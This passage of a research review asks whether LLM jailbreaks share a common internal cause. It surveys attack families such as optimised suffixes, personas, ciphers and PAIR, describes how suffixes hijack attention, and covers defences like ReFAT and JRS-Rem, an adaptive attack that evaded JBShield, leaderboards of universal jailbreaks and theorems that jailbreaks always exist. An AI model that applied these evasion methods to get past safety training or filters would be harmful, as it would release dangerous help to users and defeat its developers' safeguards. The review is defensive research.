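Coupling the signals only in the prompt or only in the answer reduced the average success rate about as much as doing both, but each protected best against different attacks. This also suggests that the attacks don't all fail at the same point. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, coupling reduced the code attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' rates to under 1%. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, and training on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

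### Attack families on a map

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama 3.1's activations for seven attack families along the three dimensions that captured the most variation. The families spread over different areas, and some overlapped with harmless prompts.

Dang and colleagues caution that these plots, which look like evidence against a common cause, can't show whether the families share a safety direction. The plots show the dimensions with the most variation, which need not be the ones that control refusal. Suppose every attack lowers a safety signal by 1 unit, while differences in style spread the attacks over 20 units in each of three other directions. The plot would show the differences in style but not the shared change. The two-dimensional map by Kang and colleagues could have the opposite problem and make different attacks look alike.

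### How suffixes reach the refusal signal

Optimised suffixes could produce the same result as other attacks in a different way. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last marker before the answer. When a suffix succeeded, it supplied most of the information that attention carried to that marker in the later layers, and the harmful request supplied very little. The suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other additions tested, including a handwritten jailbreak. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more.

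Two experiments suggest that the suffixes' dominance helps the attacks succeed. Copying the attention outputs at the final markers from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed. Suppressing the dominance cut success rates by at least half, with little loss of ability on other tasks.

If little of the request reaches the point where the model prepares its answer, the refusal signal should weaken there, as Arditi and colleagues saw in their suffix experiment. That would explain why Ball and colleagues could use a direction derived from suffix attacks to stop role-play attacks. But the handwritten jailbreak dominated attention less than the suffix did, so it probably weakens refusal in another way. Limiting attention to the suffix might therefore stop only suffix attacks, while restoring the refusal signal might stop both.

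### An experiment that could decide

A decisive study would run the same attacks on several current large models and use causal tests to compare the attacks. These should include encoded requests, which weaker models often can't read. Researchers could first ask each model harmless questions in each encoding, then leave out any encoding the model can't follow.

Current models may also differ in how they respond to the same attacks. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the most likely openings of an answer with and without an attack. For Gemma 4, 75.6% of the risky openings that became most likely under attack were outside the top 100 without it. For Qwen 3.8, the most common pattern (56.7%) was an opening that was already a candidate without the attack but became risky only after it. The paper warns that these patterns describe the answers and do not identify causes, but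 they are still a reason to avoid drawing conclusions from one model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides a useful framework for choosing attacks. It sorts single-message attacks into 17 mechanisms, although its prompts are secret. A study would need to add long conversations, as well as unsuccessful prompts of similar length and form as controls.

The main test would reverse the internal change caused by attack *i* while the model reads a request disguised by attack *j*. To tell a repair from a general push towards refusal, researchers would do this with both harmful and harmless requests and compute

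$$T_{ij} = P_{ij}(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P_{ij}(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

If the model then refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones, *T* is only 0.05, and the reversal has made it refuse nearly everything. If it refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, *T* is 0.90, and the reversal has restored its ability to tell them apart. The researchers would also need to measure *T* with no reversal and with a random change of the same size.

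They could then use the shared part of the change to predict which attempts succeed within an attack they had left out. A common cause should both predict success and restore refusals when reversed, so this would combine the strengths of the two earlier studies. Outside researchers could do this on large open models, but only developers have access to the activations of closed ones. Google has already tested probes on its own models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that no single method did best across all changes in the type of input.

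High values of *T* for every pair of attacks, including pairs with ciphers, would be strong evidence for a common cause. If repairs derived from personas also worked against suffixes, and vice versa, but neither worked against ciphers, the common cause would cover only attacks in which the model can still detect the harm.

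## Whether one repair protects against unfamiliar attacks

If different families of jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, a repair that removes it should also stop attacks the repair's designers never considered. Researchers can test this with just a repaired model and some unfamiliar attacks, without first working out which internal signal matters.

### The held-out attack test

In a held-out attack test, researchers build a defence using some attack families and measure how well it works on a family they left out. Testing it on new requests is not enough if they use an attack family the defence was built on.

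Even a large fall in the success rate can mislead, because extra safety training of any sort may make a model refuse more. Researchers can control for this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of ordinary refusal training. For a left-out family *j*, the benefit that belongs to the repair is

$$G_j = \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}(j) - \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}(j)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time on the original model, 40% after ordinary refusal training and 10% after the repair. The repair accounts for 30 points of the drop, and ordinary refusal training would have produced the other 20. If the attacks share a cause, *G* should be clearly positive for every family, as long as the repaired copy doesn't refuse more harmless requests than the control.

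A failed test is harder to interpret because the repair may have removed only part of the cause. Several repairs have partly passed. Training a model to recover from a harmful start also weakened suffix attacks, and training on combined skills protected against new mixtures of known tactics. The coupling method in *HARC* worked well against persona and rewording attacks but poorly against requests hidden in code.

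### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most tests use fixed attacks, which researchers prepare in advance and leave unchanged. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A fixed test measures an average over some list *F* of attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for the best one in the much larger set *A* of everything they could write:

$$\text{fixed} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{a \in F} \text{ASR}(a), \qquad \text{adaptive} = \max_{a \in A}\, \text{ASR}(a)$$

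If a defence always stops 99 of 100 disguises and always misses the other, the average attack success rate across all 100 is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one it misses succeeds every time.

The difference matters for the common-cause claim because a model can do well on a fixed list of attacks either by losing the weakness they exploit or by learning to recognise each disguise on the list. Changing the disguise should help an attacker much more in the second case. But a successful adaptive attack doesn't prove that the original weakness survived, because it may exploit a different weakness or a flaw in the defence.

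*aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, gives an idea of how large the gap can be. It scores models out of 100 for resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks, to ciphers, and to PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers:

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Ciphers | Repeated rewording (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
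| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

PAIR adapts to a model's answers but doesn't use information about how the developer built the defence, so it is a weaker test than a true adaptive attack. Repeated tries also raise its success rate. Even so, Grok and Gemini resisted well-known disguises almost perfectly but showed little resistance to new wording. Claude and Qwen resisted all three, though we can't tell from the scores whether one improvement or several were responsible.

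### Training a model to refuse without its refusal signal

If attacks suppress one internal signal, a possible repair is to train the model to refuse even when that signal is missing. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, and called the method ReFAT.

They first checked whether attacks suppress the signal, using optimised suffixes, repeated rewording, a program that evolves jailbreaks from earlier ones, and a fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks. All four moved the activations partly against the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for plain harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. But a strong enough push towards refusal could have this effect whatever the attacks had changed, as in the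 steering experiments of Ball and colleagues.

Ordinary adversarial training is slow when finding each attack takes a long search. ReFAT replaces the attack with its supposed effect. For a share *p* of the harmful requests, it subtracts the refusal direction *r* from the activations *H*, and the model has to produce a refusal anyway. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x, H - r)] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x, H)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\text{help} \mid u, H)]$$

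where *x* is a harmful request and *u* a harmless one. With the usual signal gone, the model can keep the loss low only by using other information that shows the request is harmful. Training also changes the refusal direction itself, so the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training ends, the model runs normally.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 examples meant to prevent needless refusals. The four attacks played no part in training, so all of them count as held out. Yu and colleagues tested 400 other harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three graders. Averaging their results across the three models gives these success rates:

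| Attack | Before | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 50.7% | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| Repeated rewording | 46.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Evolved jailbreaks | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 35.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 77.2% | 55.0% | 16.8% |

The benefit over ordinary refusal training, *G*, is 33 points for suffixes and 20 for rewording, but only about 9 for evolved jailbreaks and 3.5 for handwritten ones. The ReFAT models answered harmless requests that merely sound risky at least as often as the models with ordinary refusal training, so general caution doesn't explain the benefit. This is some of the best evidence that a single repair can protect against several families of jailbreaks.

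This result is weaker evidence that the attack families share the refusal signal as a cause. Yu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which finds the internal disturbance that most encourages a harmful answer and trains the model to withstand it, without singling out the refusal direction. On Llama 3, suffix attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time after this training and 13.3% after ReFAT, while rewording attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time after this training and 11.5% after ReFAT. Much of the protection may therefore come from practice at refusing under many kinds of internal disturbance. A model trained this way might also learn to rely on several signals, so that losing any one matters less, which would help even against attacks with separate causes.

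Another method in the comparison, R2D2, trains only on optimised suffixes, so its results show how far protection against one family of attacks extends to others. On Mistral, evolved jailbreaks succeeded 27.4% of the time after R2D2, compared with 50.1% after ordinary refusal training. The success rate for rewording barely differed (39.5% compared with 43.4%), and handwritten jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often after R2D2 (19.2% compared with 15.3%). R2D2 also made the model answer fewer of the harmless requests that sound risky (80.0% compared with 88.4%). Training on suffixes seems to have helped against one other family but not much against the rest.

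ReFAT's remaining failures suggest a second weakness. Some suffixes still broke Llama 3 by getting it to answer in Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues think that the refusal direction they computed from standard instructions missed how the model represents harm in other kinds of language. This is close to mismatched generalization. Their attacks also included no ciphers or long conversations. They ran the suffix and rewording programs against the repaired models, but the programs' usual objectives did not target whatever signal those models had come to rely on.

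### A repair for models that read images

Adding an image, even a blank one, to a harmful request can make a model that reads both text and images answer it. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when an image caused a model to answer a harmful request, the model still represented that request differently from harmless ones. Many of the harmful answers also included warnings. They concluded that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse, much as Zhao and colleagues found for some text attacks.

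Their defence, JRS-Rem, starts from a jailbreak direction *d*, which points from the average activation of refused requests to the average for answered ones. They computed it from 50 examples of each and scaled it to length 1. For a new request, the software runs the model with and without the image and measures how far the image has moved the activation along *d*:

$$s = (h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}}) \cdot d, \qquad h' = h_{\text{image}} - s\,d$$

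The correction applies only if *s* is more than 0.2 times the length of the movement. Suppose *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and the image moves the activation by (4, 3), which has length 5. Then *s* is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, above the threshold of 0.2 × 5 = 1. Subtracting 4.8*d* leaves a movement of (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to *d* and may still carry information about the image.

To see whether the direction was specific to one collection of requests, the researchers computed it separately from three collections and tried each version on all three. The table gives success rates for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

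| Tested on | No defence | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

Using a direction from another collection changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points compared with the original HADES direction, while the defence itself lowered the rate by about 28 to 73 points. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. But the three collections use the same method of attack and differ mainly in their requests and pictures, so this result shows only that the repair carries over to new material.

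Other tests in the paper come closer to leaving out an attack family. With the HADES direction, three attacks on LLaVA that transform or encode the request within an image succeeded less than 10% of the time, down from 63.7% to 68.4% without the defence. The success rate of an attack that shuffles the text and picture fell from 85.2% to 14.9%. The defence was less effective when the written request was harmless and only the picture conveyed the harm. On HADES, these attacks still succeeded 35.3% of the time, down from 67.0%.

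The researchers also optimised part of the picture with full knowledge of the defence. In the best of three settings, this attack succeeded on 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for a picture optimised without that knowledge. Another setting reached only 6%, even though an attacker who knows about the defence could reuse the picture that achieved 12%. This suggests that the search often missed available attacks, so a better search might succeed more often.

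All these attacks include an image, and JRS-Rem works by comparing the model's state with and without it, so the method can't be applied to text-only jailbreaks in its present form. The evidence supports a common cause for many image attacks, at least in open models of up to 19 billion parameters, but there is little evidence here on whether role-play and cipher attacks share that cause.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

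JBShield detects jailbreaks by measuring two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for the marks of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only when both are strong. Its designers reported that suffix attacks never succeeded in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a suffix attack to evade the detector, and it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against Llama 3.

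JBShield computes its jailbreak signal separately for each attack family, so the defender must know which family to expect. This makes it a poor candidate for a general repair. The adaptive attack showed that JBShield was also unreliable within a family it was built to detect. The earlier attacks' success rate of zero showed only that JBShield could detect those particular attacks.

Derya and Sunar then built a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and positions, which gives a list *f* of 15 numbers. It compares this list with the usual pattern for ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful, using the Mahalanobis distance:

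$$D^2 = (f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average list, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose a list has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 1 above average, *D*² is about 1.05, which is unremarkable. If one is 1 above average and the other 1 below, *D*² is 20, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

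An attacker now has to weaken refusal while keeping the whole pattern normal. Derya and Sunar attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

An outlier detector can flag prompts that are unusual for different reasons, so the improvement doesn't depend on jailbreaks having a common cause. The tests used suffixes, whose activations were unlike those of ordinary prompts. A persuasive request in plain English might not stand out as much.

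### Deployed chatbots

Commercial systems face attackers who keep trying new methods. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but it also found that they were taking longer to discover. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and says that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in the later one.

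Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, which would fit this increase. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. If developers had repaired a weakness shared by all jailbreaks, we would expect other subjects to become harder too. The gap suggests that they had focused their protections on the subject they feared most.

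More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In the institute's data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering effort. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers who release weights can't force users to keep a separate filter in place, which may explain part of the difference.

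FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared four commercial models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, including fictional framings, personas, false authority and encodings. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The group counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

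| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last figure is a statistical lower bound, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents as the least an attacker would probably have to spend if such a jailbreak exists. Two models therefore withstood combinations from many families, which could mean that their developers removed a common cause or that they closed many separate gaps. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, though they describe such attacks as particularly effective against the best-defended models.

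The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is more informative. Ten expert attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none was on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The attacks used the same disguises throughout, so whatever protected biology did not remove the weakness that made those disguises work in the other subjects.

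The biology count may be too low, because the automatic grader missed 33% of the real successes in that subject when the group compared it with human labels. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. But the same grader found ten universal attacks on Grok 4.3, so the error can't easily explain the whole change.

Timm and colleagues also adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording already. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) similarly write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, while researchers keep finding more. This cycle would occur whether chatbots had many separate weaknesses or a single weakness that could be reached in many ways, with each fix blocking only one, so the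 cycle alone doesn't show whether jailbreaks share one cause.

### Filters outside the model

Tests of commercial chatbots are hard to interpret because the model is only one part of the system. Many companies run separate classifiers that check the user's request, the model's answer or both. A harmful answer reaches the user only if every part lets it through:

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_{\text{input}} \times p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{output}}$$

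Each *p* is the chance that one part fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If all three are 0.9 for some jailbreak, it succeeds 73% of the time. If the company then retrains the input filter until its *p* is 0.01, the jailbreak succeeds 0.8% of the time. The product is much safer, but the model would still comply with 90% of the prompts that reached it.

A universal jailbreak of a chatbot protected by filters is weak evidence about the model's safety training, because the attacker has to get past the filters as well as the model and may use a different trick for each. The attack may work on every harmful subject because its disguise keeps the input filter from recognizing any of them. The filter could have this fault even if the model's own training had no single weak point. A failed attack also doesn't show that the model would have refused, since a filter may have blocked it.

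Companies can also change a filter without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier after release to allow more harmless questions. A researcher who tested the chatbot before and after could easily mistake the change in its behaviour for a change in the model. To learn about safety training, researchers need to test the model with the filters off, or at least record whether the model or a filter blocked each attempt.

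### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial chatbot. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that watch for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

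*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials. Fears about cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also contributed to the government's decision on 12 June to use export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the government's order an unprecedented use of export control law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the administration had issued an executive order earlier in June that made testing before release voluntary.

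In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company suspected that no developer could currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow technique would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every model.

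The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, US government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

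The 99% figure measures protection against the technique the classifier was trained to block. It also describes a filter, and the underlying model could still respond to that technique exactly as before. If jailbreaks share a cause, repairing it should weaken other techniques too, but the figure doesn't measure protection against held-out attacks. If other attacks did succeed less often, the increase in false alarms could also explain it, because a filter that blocks more of everything will block more jailbreaks.

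How much the technique resembled other jailbreaks is also debatable. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On this account, the request was for help that could serve both defenders and attackers. A system may let such a request through because the boundary between acceptable and harmful help is hard to draw, even if it would detect an openly harmful request in any disguise.

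A more useful test would use several unrelated techniques that produce the same forbidden behaviour. Anthropic could train the classifier on one technique and test it on the others, with harmless coding requests as a control. It could also try the techniques on the shared underlying model without filters, to see whether any of them depend on a weakness in the model itself.

### Removing what a jailbreak would release

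Some repairs don't depend on refusal. If a model never learned how to do something harmful, an attacker who gets it to comply will receive a poor answer. A developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the model by removing dangerous material from the training data.

How much removing material helps probably depends on the subject. Hacking draws on general skill at reading and writing code, which a company selling a coding model wants to keep, and a model with that skill might reconstruct some of what was removed. Removal may work better for knowledge that has few other uses and that a model can't easily work out.

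Such a repair can weaken every attack family at once, because role-play, ciphers and suffixes would all be used to request knowledge the model no longer has. This makes it attractive for models with public weights, where users can strip out refusals. But it would work equally well however many causes jailbreaks have, because it doesn't change why the model complies. Broad protection is evidence of a common cause only if the repair changes whether the model complies. Researchers can check this by grading willingness and quality separately, as Souly and colleagues' grader does. If a repaired model agrees to help as often as before but gives worse answers, it has lost knowledge and is still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

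## Whether the source lies in safety training or in language models generally

Better safety training has made jailbreaks rarer but has not ended them. The training may just need more improvement, or it may only expose a weakness that all language models have, or perhaps all systems that learn from examples. If the weakness is that general, better training would keep lowering attack success rates but never bring them to zero.

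The evidence on this question comes from mathematical arguments and comparisons between models. Testing a model without safety training can't settle it, because such a model has no refusals for a jailbreak to get past.

### A badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

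$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). *P* is the probability the model assigns to a text, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any text. Safety training makes α small.

A prompt *s* changes the weights. If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce the text in the prompt, the balance shifts towards it:

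$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_-}{\text{new weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The main theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable. When the bad component writes the prompt, each new sentence must raise the logarithm of the last ratio by more than β on average. Then, for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

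$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 148, so three sentences multiply them by over three million and make the bad component more likely than not. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. If safety training made the bad component another million times rarer, the result would rise to only 6.3 sentences.

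Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they don't rule out the attack. A fixed instruction to behave well adds more text the longer the instruction is. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best adds less than one sentence in this example. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text because the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component.

Wolf and colleagues tried the method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the true bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes and had it write the prompts. The original model began to express them too after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. But expressing a disagreeable attitude is much milder than helping with a crime, so the experiment is only a loose analogue of a jailbreak.

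The theorem's assumptions are also stronger than they look. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem requires one that stays bad whatever the prompt, and a model need not have one. Training might also reduce β. For instance, a model can be trained to recover from a harmful start using examples in which a refusal follows harmful text, which makes such text weaker evidence that more harm will follow. A relaxed version of the theorem allows the difference between the components to shrink as the prompt grows, but only gradually.

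One measurement suggests that safety training has the opposite effect. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger for the chat model than for the version that had only been pretrained. The length of the attack depends mainly on log(1/α)/β, so with β five times larger, an α of one in 100 would have to fall to one in 10 billion to keep the attack the same length. They leave this as a conjecture. If it is right, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt, so it is part of the cause of jailbreaks.

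### Moving a model out of its safety zone

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide each prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (the way of asking). An attacker may change only the query. They analyze pretraining and safety training in separate steps.

The pretraining step shows that a model that imitates its training text well will also imitate the harmful part. Its average error on harmful prompts is at most the sum of its overall error and a statistical allowance, divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. Error ranges from 0 to 1. If the overall error and the allowance add up to 0.02 and 10% of prompts are harmful, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. If only 1% are harmful, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because error can never exceed 1.

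The second step represents a safety-trained model's response to a harmful concept as a list of *n* probabilities, one for each possible answer. The model is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least *p*, and in the "safety zone" otherwise. Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that an attacker can move the list a distance *d* towards the harmful zone by rewording the query. The probability that a jailbreak exists within the attacker's reach is then at least

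$$1 - c\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(a + d\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* rises with the number of harmful answers. The factor *c* measures how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the safety zone that the attacker can't reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible lists. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over repeated attempts on one model.

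If there are 101 possible answers, 11 of them harmful, and *p* and *d* are both 0.1, then *a* is about 0, the number inside Φ is 1, and the formula becomes roughly 1 − 0.16*c*. With *c* = 2, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least 68%. With *c* = 10, the result is negative, so the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The theorem doesn't rule out very effective safety training, because such training would produce a large *c*. Su and colleagues think such training is unrealistic, because the harmful answers a model can learn from its training text far outnumber the safe ones people can write for it. But the theorem also assumes that rewording can move the model by *d*, and how far rewording can move a real model is most of what we want to know.

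Their proposed fix fits the idea that better training helps without solving the problem. They argue that training usually penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier version, and that this penalty preserves harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead compared the model with the earlier version given the same request plus a reminder to be ethical. Across 11 kinds of test, including plain requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

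### Why existence does not measure difficulty

Proving that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different suffixes of 20 tokens. The same existence theorem would be true whether one in a million of these suffixes works or one in 10^30. Random guessing would find a working suffix after about a million tries in the first case, but never in practice in the second.

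Wolf and colleagues give a recipe for constructing the prompt and prove that most prompts made this way succeed if they are long enough. But the recipe requires text from the bad component. They substituted a fine-tuned copy of the model for that component, and an attacker on a closed model doesn't have such a copy. Their formula limits how long the prompt needs to be, but even a short prompt can still be very hard to find.

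The theorems are therefore compatible with Britain's AI Security Institute finding jailbreaks in every system but needing far longer to find them. They are also compatible with jailbreaks having one cause or several, because a model could have one bad component that every attack brings out or a different one for each attack.

### What training on harmless answers transfers

If jailbreaks came only from mistakes in one company's safety training, they should rarely work on another company's models. Angell and colleagues found that strong attacks transfer best between models that represent harmless prompts similarly. In the later version of their study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they measured transfer by taking the prompts that scored at least τ on a source model and averaging their scores on a target model:

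$$T = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{x \in A_\tau} S_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad A_\tau = \{x : S_{\text{source}}(x) \ge \tau\}$$

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have many explanations, so the researchers also deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless prompts. To preserve the student's safeguards, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, but they never gave the teacher a harmful request. In three pairs of models from different families, similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. In one pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, on a measure that rarely exceeded 0.5 for any two models.

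After this training on harmless answers, prompts that worked on the student also worked more often on the teacher, as did suffixes that the researchers optimised on the student. Because the answers were harmless, this suggests that the teacher's weaknesses are related to how it represents text in general.

That doesn't prove the weaknesses existed before safety training. The teacher was a finished chatbot, and its answers to harmless questions reflect its pretraining, instruction training and safety training. The student may have picked up some effects of all three.

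Measured transfer could also rise because practising refusals made the student harder to jailbreak. Fewer prompts would then reach the threshold τ, and those that did would be stronger attacks on almost any model. Suppose two prompts reach τ at first and score 0.9 and 0.3 on the teacher, so transfer is their average, 0.6. If only the stronger prompt still reaches τ after training, transfer rises to 0.9, although the teacher hasn't changed and the student may be no more like it. Training another student on the same refusals, but with harmless answers from an unrelated teacher, would show how much this matters.

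Some requests may also be easy to jailbreak in many models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three properties that strongly correlate with transfer, one of which is measured on the request before anyone adds a suffix.

Persona attacks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. Angell and colleagues attribute this to ciphers relying on quirks of individual models. A weakness in shared representations might therefore explain persona attacks but not ciphers.

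### Predicting susceptibility from harmless behaviour

A model's answers to harmless prompts also help predict how easily it can be jailbroken. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave 79 models from 24 providers the same prompts and converted the answers into vectors. They predicted each model's attack success rate from the rates of the five models with the most similar answers. Harmless prompts gave predictions about as accurate as those from a typical category of harmful prompts.

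Helm and colleagues think their method captures a "general behavioral posture". This fits the idea that susceptibility is tied to more than refusals, but a company's training methods also shape its models' ordinary answers. The method's predictions usually did better than assuming that a model resembles others from the same provider, so the provider's identity can't fully explain susceptibility.

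They also tested one small Gemma 3 model under 100 different system prompts (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation). The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Pretraining and safety training were the same throughout, so they do not by themselves determine how vulnerable a model is in use.

### The same safety training on different models

A more direct approach is to give identical safety training to models with different pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two versions of each model by giving it the same instruction and safety training with the examples in a different order. Each version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

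The researchers then compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise that comes from having only 20 answers:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

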